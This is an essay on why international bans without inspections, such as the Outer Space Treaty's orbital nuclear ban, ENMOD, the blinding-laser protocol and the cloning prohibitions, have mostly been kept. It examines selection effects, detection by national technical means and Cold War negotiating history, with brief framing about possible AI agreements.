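# Why technology bans without inspections have mostly been obeyed, and whether AI bans could be

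## What the bans forbid and what they have instead of inspectors

A preemptive ban is one that states agree on before a technology is in regular use. Four such international bans cover nuclear weapons in orbit, the hostile manipulation of weather and other natural processes, laser weapons that permanently blind people, and human cloning. States adopted them between 1967 and 2005, and none of them lets international inspectors check satellites, arsenals or fertility clinics for violations.

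The bans have a good reputation despite the lack of inspections. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a survey of attempts to restrict weapons since antiquity, judge that the ban on blinding lasers has so far worked very well, and they count the ban on orbital nuclear weapons as a success, at least for a time. Governments and companies are now discussing limits on artificial intelligence that would be hard to inspect, so it matters in practice why states would keep a promise that nobody checks. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay with James McKeon that applies nuclear experience to AI, says it is fair to ask how anyone would know whether rival firms and countries were honouring such a deal.

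### The four bans

Article IV of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty bans its parties from placing objects carrying nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit around the Earth, installing such weapons on celestial bodies, or stationing them in space in any other way. It restricts only where the weapons are, so a state can build a nuclear-armed satellite and keep it in a hangar without breaking the article. The article also does not cover ballistic missiles that cross space on the way to a target, because they never enter orbit.

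The Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD) opened for signature in May 1977. It grew out of identical drafts that the United States and the Soviet Union had submitted in 1975. The UN General Assembly approved the final text by 96 votes to 8, with 30 abstentions, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs page *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*. The ban is narrower than its title suggests. A forbidden act must have a hostile purpose, must injure another party to the convention, and must have effects that are widespread, long-lasting or severe, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's legal factsheet *1976 Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Hostile Use* (2026). The negotiators attached understandings that define "widespread" as covering several hundred square kilometres, "long-lasting" as lasting for months or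 about a season, and "severe" as involving serious disruption or harm to human life, resources or other assets. An army that made it rain for a week on fifty square kilometres of enemy road would probably comply with the convention unless the harm was serious. The convention does not ban research or development.

Blinding lasers are covered by Protocol IV to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty to which states add protocols on particular weapons. The protocol, which dates from October 1995, prohibits the use and transfer of laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, whether that is their only combat function or one of several. Lasers for range-finding and targeting remain legal, even if they incidentally blind someone. The protocol does not prohibit developing, making or storing blinding lasers, partly because negotiators thought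 a production ban would need inspection. Louise Doswald-Beck, an ICRC lawyer who took part in the talks, reports in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) that ten states wanted to forbid production. Four opposed this, arguing that it would need verification measures and that there was no time to negotiate them. The chairman also thought that a production ban would require intrusive checks.

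No single treaty covers reproductive cloning. The closest is the Council of Europe's *Human Rights and Biomedicine (Additional Protocol)* (1998), which prohibits any intervention "seeking to create" a human being who shares the same nuclear gene set as another, living or dead. Laurance, then health editor of *The Independent*, reported that nineteen countries signed it on the first day. Britain did not sign because it had not yet signed the parent convention, though its health department welcomed the ban. Signing alone does not make a state a party. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* records that Denmark signed on the first day but lists no ratification.

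The only global measure against human cloning is the UN General Assembly's nonbinding *United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning* (2005), which passed by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. UN News reported in *UN committee approves international declaration against human cloning* that it followed failed efforts to write a binding treaty. The declaration asks governments to outlaw all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity", which lets each government decide how much to forbid. Criminal penalties exist only where national laws impose them.

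### What the texts provide for compliance

Compliance means conduct that is consistent with an obligation. Monitoring is the collection of information about that conduct. Verification is the broader set of agreed procedures, such as inspections, declarations and data exchange, by which parties check one another. *Verification for Outer Space Security* (2024), a paper by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), divides verification into three steps, which are monitoring, analysing the information collected, and judging whether a state has complied. UNIDIR stresses that this judgement is often political, because governments consider more than the technical findings when they decide whether to accuse a state.

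A state can also monitor others without their consent. Arms controllers use the term national technical means for a state's own instruments for watching others from outside, such as satellites, radar and seismometers. In the Cold War treaties, the phrase mainly referred to reconnaissance satellites (West and Doucet 2022, *A Security Regime for Outer Space*). Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which had no inspections, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's instruments or impede them by concealment. None of the four bans contains such a promise. ENMOD and, in a weaker form, the Outer Space Treaty instead contain a consultation clause, which lets parties raise doubts about compliance but gives nobody a right to inspect.

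| Text | When a party has doubts | Duties at home | Right to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | Consultation about harmful interference (Art. IX); requests to observe the flight of space objects (Art. X) | Authorise and supervise private space activity (Art. VI); publish information as far as feasible (Art. XI) | Visits to stations and vehicles on the Moon and other celestial bodies (Art. XII); none in orbit |
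| ENMOD (1977) | Consultation, a committee of experts, complaint to the UN Security Council (Art. V) | Prohibit and prevent breaches under its jurisdiction (Art. IV) | None |
| Protocol IV on blinding lasers (1995) | Nothing at first; consultation and a pool of experts since 2006 | Train armed forces to avoid blinding (Art. 2); national reports since 2006 | None |
| European cloning protocol (1998) | The Council of Europe may ask a party to explain how its law gives effect to the rules | Sanctions in national law, under the parent convention | None |
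| UN cloning declaration (2005) | Nothing | A call to pass prohibitions | None |

The Outer Space Treaty's provisions for checking compliance are weaker than they look. Article XII opens all stations, installations, equipment and vehicles on the Moon and other celestial bodies to visitors from other parties, on a basis of reciprocity and with reasonable advance notice. It gives no access to objects in Earth orbit, where a nuclear weapon would be most useful. Article IX provides for consultation when one party's planned activity might interfere harmfully with another's peaceful use of space, which suits a risk of collision or contamination better than a suspicion about a satellite's cargo. Article X requires a party only to consider requests to view its launches "on a basis of equality", and the two states must then agree on the conditions. This is a weaker obligation than Scharre and Lamberth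 describe when they write that the treaty requires states to let others view launches.

ENMOD has the fullest procedure of the four for handling suspected violations. A party that suspects a violation can consult the other state directly or ask the UN Secretary-General to convene a committee of experts, which may make findings of fact but has no right to enter any state's territory. The party can also complain to the Security Council, which may open an enquiry if none of its five permanent members objects. The parties have done little to maintain this procedure, and have held review conferences only in 1984 and 1992. When the Secretary-General asked in 2013 whether they wanted a third, fewer than the necessary ten said yes, according to the ICRC.

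Protocol IV originally had no compliance mechanism. Austria had proposed an article requiring parties to consult one another over problems of interpretation and application, and India strongly supported it. By Doswald-Beck's account, the negotiators dropped it mainly because they had used up their time on the wording of the ban. Eleven years later, in 2006, the CCW's parties agreed to consult on any concern about legal obligations, to report each year on matters such as military instruction and legislation, and to set up a pool of experts who can help on request, according to UNODA's *CCW Compliance Mechanism*. The national reports can tell other governments what soldiers learn in training, but they are unlikely to reveal a weapon that the reporting government wants to hide.

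Bans of this type could have included verification. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which was also partly preemptive, closed a continent to military bases and weapons tests before anyone had a serious military presence there. It gave its leading parties the right to send observers to any station at any time, without the advance notice that a visit to a lunar base would require. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 goes much further. Its members declare their relevant activities when they join and every year afterwards, inspectors may install monitoring instruments on site, and any member may demand a challenge inspection of another. When UNIDIR wrote in 2024, no member had ever demanded one, though investigators had used other procedures to look into alleged chemical attacks. In 1988 the UN Disarmament Commission called adequate and effective verification an essential element of all arms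 limitation and disarmament agreements, which would imply that the four bans should have done badly.

### What it means to keep a ban

Whether these bans have done badly depends on the standard. People who call a ban "observed" may mean that nobody has proved a breach, that nobody seriously suspects one, or that no state is even preparing to do what the ban forbids. The second standard is harder to meet than the first because suspicion requires far less evidence than proof.

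None of these standards exactly matches the legal texts. A government can stockpile blinding lasers and still comply with Protocol IV as long as it neither uses nor transfers them, though few people would say the ban was working well in that case. The European cloning protocol is stricter, because an intervention that seeks to create a clone is a breach even if no child is born. The easiest standard to meet is that no breach has been proven, and it is even easier to meet when nobody has the job of proving breaches.

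Scharre and Lamberth instead call arms control successful when it restrains what states do, and they treat success as a matter of degree because few agreements have no violations at all. Compliance alone doesn't meet this test, since a state can comply perfectly with a ban that doesn't change its behaviour. If states sign only the rules they would have followed anyway, compliance will be high for that reason alone, which is known as a selection effect.

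### Gain, detection and other costs

A small model helps to keep the possible reasons for compliance apart. It is an illustration, and nobody has measured its quantities for any of the four bans. Suppose that a party complies when

g < p × c + n

Here g, the party's incentive to defect, is how much more it would gain from a breach than from the best lawful alternative. The chance that others catch the party is p, and c is the harm it would suffer if caught, for example from sanctions, lost allies or retaliation in kind. The last term, n, covers burdens the party bears whether or not anyone finds out, such as the trouble of hiding the work or finding competent people willing to do it.

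If p is 0.5, c is 10 and n is 1, the right-hand side is 0.5 × 10 + 1 = 6, so a party that would gain 2 from a breach complies, while one that would gain 20 does not. Better detection would not deter the second party, because even certain discovery (p = 1) raises the right-hand side only to 11.

Rearranging the inequality shows that a ban needs a chance of detection above (g − n) / c. For the party with a gain of 2, the chance must exceed 1 in 10, which satellites, journalists or a technician who talks might well achieve. If the gain were below 1, the ban would need no detection at all. For the party with a gain of 20, the formula gives 1.9, which is higher than any probability can be. Even with certain detection, the other parties would have to raise the penalty above 19, or make the breach itself less attractive or more burdensome. Inspectors therefore matter most when the gain is large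 enough to tempt a party but the penalty would outweigh it if detection were likely. UNIDIR describes this effect when it argues that guaranteed inspection rights and effective monitoring can deter a state that fears the political consequences of exposure.

Because g measures the gain over the best lawful alternative, an effective weapon may still offer little gain from a breach. Protocol IV leaves armies free to use dazzlers, lasers that blind an enemy temporarily. Scharre and Lamberth think this helps to explain the ban's success, because a dazzler has much the same effect on the battlefield. The gain from using a banned laser instead may therefore be close to zero.

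Each of the main explanations for the bans' good record relies on one part of the inequality. If nobody wanted the forbidden thing, g was low from the start and the other terms hardly matter. If states expected others to notice a breach and respond, p × c was high, and national technical means did much of what inspectors do elsewhere. If scientists and doctors refused to take part, n was high, because a government or a clinic would have had to recruit from a small and unwilling pool. A researcher can add to n by refusing to join a forbidden project, or to p by joining and later talking to a journalist. Stigma, the harm to reputation from having or using a thing widely regarded as abhorrent, belongs mostly to c, since a reputation suffers only when others know. Where officials share the abhorrence, it deters them even from a secret breach, and that part belongs to n.

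The model leaves out a good deal. It treats a state as one decision-maker with one estimate of p, but a defence ministry and a foreign ministry may disagree about p. The decision also depends on what the party believes about detection, which may be far from the truth. And g can change while the treaty stays the same, since an invention, a war or a rival's breach may make a useless weapon tempting.

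The good record may be partly an illusion, because some breaches may have gone undetected. The inequality has no separate term for this possibility, but it too depends on p, the chance that the rest of the world would know about a breach. A low p makes cheating safer and also hides it, so where detection is poor, we should expect a clean record whether or not everyone complied.

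## The view that nobody wanted the banned thing

The simplest explanation for why these bans have mostly been obeyed is that the parties did not want what they gave up. If so, the lack of inspectors made no difference.

The clearest example is Protocol I to the CCW, an obscure companion to the blinding laser ban. States adopted it in 1980, and it forbids weapons whose primary effect is to injure people with fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the body. Surgeons have more trouble finding splinters of glass or plastic than splinters of steel, so the wounded suffer more. The army that fires them gains little, because an ordinary steel fragment already puts a soldier out of action. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre's follow-up to their historical survey, gives bullets that leave glass in the wound as an example of a weapon that is unusually cruel without being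 unusually useful. No army depended on such weapons in 1980, so even a century of perfect compliance would not show whether states keep uninspected promises to give up something useful.

Lamberth and Scharre conclude that arms control mostly succeeds for weapons that are not especially valuable. Most governments have renounced chemical weapons, while nuclear disarmament remains out of reach even though nuclear weapons cause far more suffering. Lamberth and Scharre attribute this difference to the unique political value of nuclear weapons.

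### Why high compliance proves little

Political scientists have a general version of this argument, which covers trade and pollution as well as weapons. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) were answering a group of scholars they called the managerial school, who had found that states usually comply with treaties and that the threat of punishment has little to do with it. Downs and colleagues accepted this finding but rejected the school's inference that future treaties could also do without much enforcement.

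They compare treaties to the programme of a school concert. Suppose that a school board cuts rehearsals by three quarters, and a board member then counts no more wrong notes from the orchestra than before. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestra may have switched to easier pieces. States also choose which rules to negotiate, and they rarely spend years on rules that they expect one another to break. The treaties that exist are therefore a biased sample of those that states could have written.

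To correct for this, Downs and colleagues consider each treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties bring larger benefits, but the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits do. In their example, two countries would each charge a 100 percent tariff without a treaty. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent will hold if each side expects two periods of retaliation for cheating. Cuts of more than about 37 percent will not hold, even if a single violation would permanently restore full tariffs.

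It follows that governments which cannot or will not punish one another will write shallow treaties and then keep them. We would see good compliance without enforcement whether states kept all their promises or promised only what they meant to do anyway. Downs and colleagues find that many American arms agreements fit the second explanation. The treaty from the second round of Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT II), for instance, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. They admit that the treaties from the end of the Cold War cut much deeper without any provision for punishment. They hesitate to count these as counterexamples because that depends on what the Soviet Union would have done without them, and it was about to disappear.

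The depth measure proposed by Downs and colleagues works poorly for preemptive bans. They suggest estimating depth either from what states were doing when they signed or from where the recent trend was taking them. The first method gives almost every preemptive ban a depth of zero, since hardly anyone is yet doing the forbidden thing. That estimate can be too low, because a state can give up a great deal by renouncing a weapon it was about to build. The second method is fairer, but a technology that barely exists has no trend to extend. For these bans we have to look at programmes, budgets and what officials said at the time.

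Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, tried to measure the selection effect for a single promise. Under Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's agreement, a country promises not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions such as imports. The political scientist Beth Simmons had found that countries that accepted this duty were up to 27 percent less likely to impose restrictions. Von Stein compares such findings to a drug trial in which patients choose whether to take the drug. Any later difference in health may come from the drug or from whatever made people choose it.

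Von Stein studied records for up to 133 countries between 1967 and 1997 and found that countries changed their behaviour before they signed. Over roughly the four years before signing, the share imposing restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent. Countries in those years already behaved like countries that had signed. Von Stein then built a statistical model in which hidden causes, such as a government's commitment to liberal economics, could affect both the decision to sign and later conduct. Selection accounted for between 31 and 95 percent of the treaty's effect as estimated by the ordinary method, depending on how recently a country had last imposed restrictions. In the first year without restrictions, signatories were still 13 percent less likely to bring them back. By the second year, the legal commitment made almost no difference.

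Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain its members, so evidence of screening does not show that the promise has no effect. They also criticised the assumptions of the new model and argued that selection bias explains little of the gap between the two sets of results. The theoretical point seems right to the extent that von Stein's own figures still show some effect, at least for a year. One reason not to apply the numbers to weapons bans is that the International Monetary Fund acted as a gatekeeper, generally urging countries to sign only after they had dropped most of their restrictions. Nobody vets a state that wants to join ENMOD, and other governments learn little about a state's intentions when it can sign without giving anything up.

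### Habit, law and the cost of reopening a question

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) is the managerial school's best-known statement. Chayes and Chayes concede that neither side can verify how well states comply in general, because nobody knows how to count compliance. For example, it is unclear how to weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They therefore treat a general tendency to comply as a working assumption and give reasons for thinking it plausible.

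One reason governments obey treaties is that they have limited time for analysis and do not constantly recalculate the costs and benefits of each one. Unless something important has changed, officials follow the rule already in place. An official who proposes an outright violation also has to persuade many colleagues whose normal work is following rules. A treaty also changes how other states interpret an act. Without the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States would have answered a Soviet missile defence with some limited military or political move. On this view, building the same system in breach of the treaty would have provoked broad hostility and damaged cooperation for years.

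Chayes and Chayes accept part of the selection argument when they note that no state has to join a treaty that does not suit its interests. They add that years of negotiation can change what a government thinks its interests are. They disagree with Downs and colleagues about what happens later, when a state would no longer agree to the rule if it were choosing again. If Downs and colleagues are right, compliance should fail at about that point unless someone is ready to punish a breach, whereas Chayes and Chayes's view implies that it should often last longer, out of routine and a sense of obligation.

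Several kinds of evidence could help separate the two explanations. If states abandoned a practice before the treaty, the treaty did not make them stop. If states outside the treaty also abstain, something other than the legal promise is probably holding them back. The best evidence for Chayes and Chayes would be a document showing that officials wanted a forbidden weapon and gave it up because of the treaty. Signatures alone are weak evidence of what a state wants, since the Soviet Union joined the ban on biological weapons and kept developing them in secret. ENMOD is a good test case because one of the two powers that drafted it had already used weather modification in war.

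### Rainmaking over Indochina

From 1967 to 1972 the United States seeded clouds over North Vietnam's supply routes through Laos, in a secret programme best known as Operation Popeye. Most of the reliable figures come from a top-secret briefing of March 1974, published in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Weather Modification* (1974). The Pentagon's research office proposed the idea in 1966. In a trial that October, crews seeded 56 clouds over southern Laos, and more than 85 percent of the clouds they tested reacted as hoped. Operational flights began on 20 March 1967 and continued every rainy season until 5 July 1972.

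The crews dropped cartridges that released silver or lead iodide into the rising air inside a cloud. The particles made supercooled water droplets freeze, which released heat. The heat pushed the cloud higher and drew in more moist air from below, until the cloud collapsed into a shower. The aim was to lengthen the season in which unpaved roads were too wet for trucks, and to cause landslides and wash out river crossings. Aircraft flew 2,602 sorties and used 47,409 cartridges in total, and the programme cost about $3.6 million a year.

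Nobody knows how much rain this produced. The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that seeding had raised rainfall by up to 30 percent in limited areas, but there were too few rain gauges on the ground, so it based the estimate on theory and the number of cartridges used. The briefers reported that sensors in eastern Laos had detected over 9,000 enemy supply movements a week at the beginning of April 1971 and fewer than 900 by the end of June, but the monsoon closes those roads at that time of year anyway. One of the two sharpest weekly falls that June came during the heaviest seeding, and the other during a typhoon. The officer giving the briefing called the results "certainly limited and unverifiable". In Science for the People's *Weather Modification and War*, a cloud physicist who worked in the field in the 1960s recalls that there was no statistical proof that attempts to increase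 rain or tame hurricanes had worked.

The weapon was a poor one, as the selection argument would predict, but it is less clear that nobody wanted it. The Air Force kept the programme going for six rainy seasons because it was cheap and seemed to help. The programme also ended as the press was exposing it. In 1971 the columnist Jack Anderson mentioned rainmaking over the Ho Chi Minh trail, and *The Texas Observer* (1972) pointed to a passage in the Pentagon Papers about using "Pop Eye" to make infiltration routes harder to travel. *The New York Times* published a long account on 3 July 1972, and the last flight took place two days later. The briefers gave no reason for stopping, and the timing may be a coincidence, but embarrassment would explain the decision to stop at least as well as disappointment with the rain.

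### How the treaty came to exclude small storms

In July 1973 the Senate voted 82 to 10 for a resolution by Claiborne Pell, a Democrat from Rhode Island, urging the government to seek a ban. Pell's draft treaty was far stricter than ENMOD. It banned any use of weather modification as a weapon, including efforts to increase rain or clear fog, as well as research aimed at such weapons. Six months later the administration had not acted, and Pell blamed the armed forces, which he said wanted to keep all their options open.

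The officials who testified in January 1974 were evasive about military value but spoke more openly about verification. Herman Pollack of the State Department told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that a small plane could seed a rain cloud and that other countries would find this very hard to prove. Civilian and military research would also be hard to tell apart, since airports and air forces both want to disperse fog. Benjamin Forman, a Pentagon lawyer, said his department did not oppose a treaty but did not know whether anyone could verify one, and wanted to wait for a study.

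Pollack disclosed that an earlier review had led the administration to rule out changing the climate for hostile purposes, even if someone discovered how. The administration had not ruled out modifying the weather. Pell compared climate change to strategic warfare, because it would last for years, and weather modification to tactical warfare, because it would affect an area for a short time. Howard Taubenfeld, a law professor who testified the same day, guessed that the Defense Department might accept a treaty limited to large-scale uses. He doubted that anyone would use such weapons, because the victim could threaten nuclear retaliation. He saw no moral reason to outlaw small-scale uses, and asked why an army that may blow up an enemy soldier on arrival may not turn the road to mud so that he never gets there.

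The committee released the secret briefing in May 1974. Some six weeks later, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev agreed at their Moscow summit to discuss the dangers of environmental warfare, and the identical drafts of 1975 followed. Those drafts contained the threshold of "widespread, long-lasting or severe" effects and did not restrict research. Much as Taubenfeld had guessed, the two powers renounced roughly what the American government had already decided never to do, and kept more freedom to do the sort of thing that government had actually done. This is strong evidence of selection, although the selection operated more through the treaty's wording than through the choice of whether to sign. Pell's version would have been a deeper agreement, as Downs and colleagues use the term, and a much better test of whether states keep uninspected promises.

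### Whether anyone could breach ENMOD

Some feasible hostile acts might cross the threshold, since they need only one of the three effects. The Pentagon's briefers said that continuous seeding in ideal conditions could merge clouds into a storm about 20 miles across, covering roughly 800 square kilometres, which probably counts as "widespread". Popeye was also meant to extend the rainy season, which might make its effects long-lasting, although a single seeded storm usually ended within half an hour. If the operation took place today against another party, a competent lawyer could argue either that it crossed the threshold or that it didn't.

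Proof would be much harder, because the accuser would have to show that the rain would not have fallen anyway. The briefers said that annual rainfall ordinarily varied by more than anything they could induce, and even with full access to their own programme's flight records they could not establish its effect. Steering a hurricane into an enemy's coast would leave less room for doubt, but nobody knew how to do that in 1974 and nobody does now. ENMOD therefore bans some acts that nobody can carry out and others that an accuser could hardly prove, so its clean record would look much the same whatever its parties had intended.

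No party is publicly known to have used ENMOD's complaint procedure or convened its committee of experts. The most serious occasion to do so came in 1991, when Iraqi troops retreating from Kuwait set fire to more than 600 oil wells. Iraq had signed ENMOD but never ratified it, and lawyers disagreed over whether burning oil counts as manipulating a natural process. In 2018 an Iranian general accused Israel of stealing Iran's clouds, and an official at Iran's meteorological service replied that this was impossible. More than a hundred states have never joined ENMOD, and none of them is known to have used rainmaking in war since 1972 either, so it is hard to credit the treaty with this restraint.

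ENMOD permits peaceful weather modification at any scale, and some countries now run it as a large public service. In 2020 China announced that it would extend its artificial rain and snow operations to more than 5.5 million square kilometres by 2025, an area over half the size of the country. A party with such a programme already has the aircraft, trained crews and silver iodide that Popeye required. ENMOD constrains that party only when it faces an enemy whose roads turn to mud in the rain.

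## The view that a breach would be seen

Rainmaking is hard to police because nobody can tell a seeded storm from a natural one. A nuclear explosion in the open air is far easier to recognise. It scatters radioactive debris that aircraft can collect far downwind, and it produces pressure waves and electromagnetic pulses that distant instruments record. A state that breaks a ban on such explosions should expect its rivals to find out, even without inspectors on its territory.

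The second explanation for the bans' good record, based on cases like this, is that inspectors add little when national technical means already make detection likely. This argument is strongest when a breach is large, gives off some signal, or involves a weapon that is useless until its owner deploys it. An orbital bomb, for example, threatens nobody until a rocket has carried it past other countries' radar.

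### A test ban without the underground tests

The clearest success is the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed in Moscow on 5 August 1963. It forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, outer space and under water, and it has no inspectors. The three countries had already carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958 alone, so the ban was not preemptive.

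*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces the negotiations through declassified American documents. In the summer of 1958, an international conference of scientists in Geneva concluded that a network of 170 control posts would detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton, less than a tenth of the force of the Hiroshima bomb, and 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons. But seismographs also register earthquakes, and the American and Soviet scientists disagreed about how well anyone could tell these apart from underground explosions.

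The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, and the two sides spent years haggling over the number of visits. American officials started at 20 a year, enough to sample a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, and later treated eight to ten as sufficient to deter cheating. By 1 April 1963 the American and British offer was down to seven inspections and seven automatic seismic stations, according to the administrative history of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA). Kennedy was willing to consider five inspections, but Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, would accept no more than three. As Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*, neither side's number came from a technical expert. Each government had made a political judgement about how much doubt it could tolerate.

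Khrushchev had his own reason for keeping the number low. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". In July 1963 the negotiators set underground tests aside and finished the treaty in ten days. America's military leaders, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, accepted it on conditions that included expanding the country's own monitoring.

Selection explains this record less well than it explains ENMOD's, because the two superpowers gave up kinds of testing they were using. They had tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, and in April 1963 the Joint Chiefs argued that the United States could keep its lead in nuclear weapons only by testing "in all environments". Other nuclear states still wanted atmospheric tests. France and China refused to sign the treaty and went on testing in the atmosphere for years.

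Still, the parties gave up less than it seems, because they could move their tests underground, at greater expense. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty furthered the arms race by making underground tests routine. A party that cheated would have gained only the advantage of an atmospheric test over an underground one, and near-certain detection was enough to outweigh that. It might not have been enough to protect a ban on all testing, even with perfect seismographs.

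### How the orbital ban came to have no inspectors

The ban on testing in space came about partly because of Starfish Prime, a 1.4-megaton bomb that the United States set off about 400 kilometres above the Pacific in July 1962. *The Cosmic Bomb* (Buono 2025) describes how the sky over Hawaii turned lime green, then pink, then deep red, while hundreds of street lamps went out on Oahu. The explosion also filled part of the Earth's radiation belts with electrons, which burned out the solar cells of passing satellites. Buono counts at least six damaged satellites, while *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty* (Porteous 2025) counts eight of the 24 then in orbit.

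Anyone who could see the Pacific sky would have noticed that test. A bomb left in orbit gives no such signal and looks like any other satellite on ground radar. The orbital ban is therefore a much harder case for the view that breaches would be seen, as American officials knew when they agreed to it.

When President Eisenhower proposed keeping nuclear weapons out of space in 1960, he followed normal American policy and asked for "appropriate verification" through the United Nations. In the spring of 1962, Canada's foreign minister surprised the Americans by proposing to ban nuclear weapons in space without waiting for general disarmament. On 26 May President Kennedy ordered the State Department to form a committee on space negotiations. The order, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 156* (1962), singled out satellite reconnaissance. Kennedy wanted a negotiating position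 that would neither restrict the United States nor risk "compromising highly classified programs".

The committee's members disliked the idea of a ban, with or without inspections. Defence officials feared that foreign inspectors near American spacecraft would learn about the spy satellites, which were so sensitive that until 1992 the government hid the existence of the office that ran them. Inspections also seemed to be of limited use, because although officials thought someone might be able to check a payload before launch, the United States had no way to detect a nuclear weapon once it was in orbit. The committee nevertheless advised "firm opposition" to the Canadian idea on the ground that it provided for no inspections. Porteous describes this advice as unanimous, although Buono mentions disagreements within the committee.

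Kennedy was ready to accept the recommendation, but in a memo that July he first asked "whether our position on insistence on inspection must be maintained on all subjects". He wanted to know whether each side could monitor the other with its own instruments, under a ban that amounted to a declaration of intent. Raymond Garthoff, a State Department official and the committee's executive secretary, had to admit that the committee had not fully assessed that option, and Kennedy ordered more study.

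The Joint Chiefs objected to the new idea because they thought orbital weapons might soon rival missiles launched from land and submarines, and because they did not want a precedent for arms control without inspection. They also warned that the Soviet Union would be free for a time to develop such a weapon secretly. The CIA worried that Soviet negotiators would try to add a ban on spy satellites. Kennedy overruled them in early October 1962. Kaysen's memo announcing the decision to the Secretary of State and others said the president wanted to hear before anyone took the proposal to the United Nations. When American officials approached the Soviet government on 17 October, it demanded that the United States give up its bases in Europe and Asia in return.

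A private conversation in September 1963 restarted progress toward a ban. The Soviet diplomat Igor Usachev told Garthoff that his government had been "very wary" of possible inspection requirements, and Garthoff replied that the United States would not insist on any. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, soon publicly proposed a ban. On 17 October the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 1884 by acclamation, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The resolution called on states not to station nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in space, and Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty later turned this into law. The three governments that had made the test ban signed the treaty on 27 January 1967, and the US Senate approved it by 88 votes to 0.

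By then both superpowers had reason to leave satellites alone. The Soviet Union had long denounced American reconnaissance from space as a violation of its sovereignty, but dropped the objection in 1963 as its own spy satellites became useful. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, October 8, among Committee of Principals* records a meeting of senior officials nine days before the resolution passed. The CIA's representative asked whether the Soviets would agree not to debate other uses of space. Secretary of State Dean Rusk thought they would and that they were tacitly accepting reconnaissance. The representative replied that this had been the CIA's only problem.

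### What officials relied on instead

American officials accepted a ban whose violation they might not notice, partly because they thought little of orbital weapons. A satellite circles the Earth on a fixed path, so a bomb on board cannot strike a given target whenever its owner likes. Robert Buchheim of the Rand Corporation, a research institute close to the Air Force, calculated that bringing a warhead straight down would take a prohibitive amount of propulsion, and that the amount became reasonable only if the descent began several thousand miles from the target. In 1962 American intelligence judged that orbital weapons would remain inferior to ordinary long-range missiles until the end of the decade, because they were less accurate, slower to respond and more vulnerable. That September the Deputy Secretary of Defense, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that putting such weapons in orbit was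 "just not a rational military strategy" for the foreseeable future.

Some people wanted orbital bombs, or at least the right to build them, even though this explanation sounds like the view that nobody wanted the banned thing. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security* likewise describes the superpowers as closing off "unattractive avenues for military competition". But Air Force generals had asked to begin research in 1958, and the strategist Thomas Schelling suggested that a few bombs in orbit might help to deter a surprise attack. At the meeting of 8 October 1963, the Joint Chiefs' representative said they had wished to reserve the right to place small nuclear weapons in orbit, where they might shoot down missiles. He conceded that using this right would mean withdrawing from the arrangement.

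Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, gave the best argument at that meeting for relying on outside observation. He said the number of objects in orbit would be fairly small, so if 100 to 500 appeared, there would be "a reason to worry". A few hidden bombs would add little to the arsenals already on the ground, while a force big enough to matter would need too many launches to go unnoticed. Wiesner also rejected the exception for small defensive weapons because it would make the ban harder to monitor. Once states could legitimately fill orbit with nuclear-armed satellites, a large number would no longer prove a breach, and the arrangement would lose its "one check".

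Wiesner's reasoning fits the earlier inequality, in which a state complies when its gain from cheating is below p × c + n. Suppose again that the loss from being caught (c) is 10 and the other burdens (n) come to 1. All the numbers here are invented. One hidden bomb might bring a gain of 0.5 with a 1 percent chance of detection (p). The threshold is then 1.1, so the state complies. Three hundred bombs might bring a gain of 8, but with a 95 percent chance of detection the threshold is 10.5, and the state still complies. If thirty bombs brought a gain of 3 and only a 10 percent chance of detection, however, the threshold would be 2 and the ban would fail. Wiesner was in effect assuming that no such middle range existed, which was reasonable when there were only a few dozen satellites to watch.

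Officials also wanted a way to respond to a breach. The American armed forces were developing two systems that could destroy a satellite with a nuclear explosion. Program 505 used modified Nike Zeus missiles, which could reach only about 200 nautical miles up and needed five hours to respond. Program 437, to which Kennedy gave top priority in August 1963, used Thor missiles and needed 36 hours of tracking data before a launch. Firing either risked damaging friendly satellites, as Starfish Prime had done. A third project, Program 922, might have provided a real way to verify the treaty. Its interceptors were supposed to inspect satellites at close range, and planners considered fitting them with detectors for nuclear material. The program lost its funding as the Vietnam War strained the budget, and it never flew a test mission.

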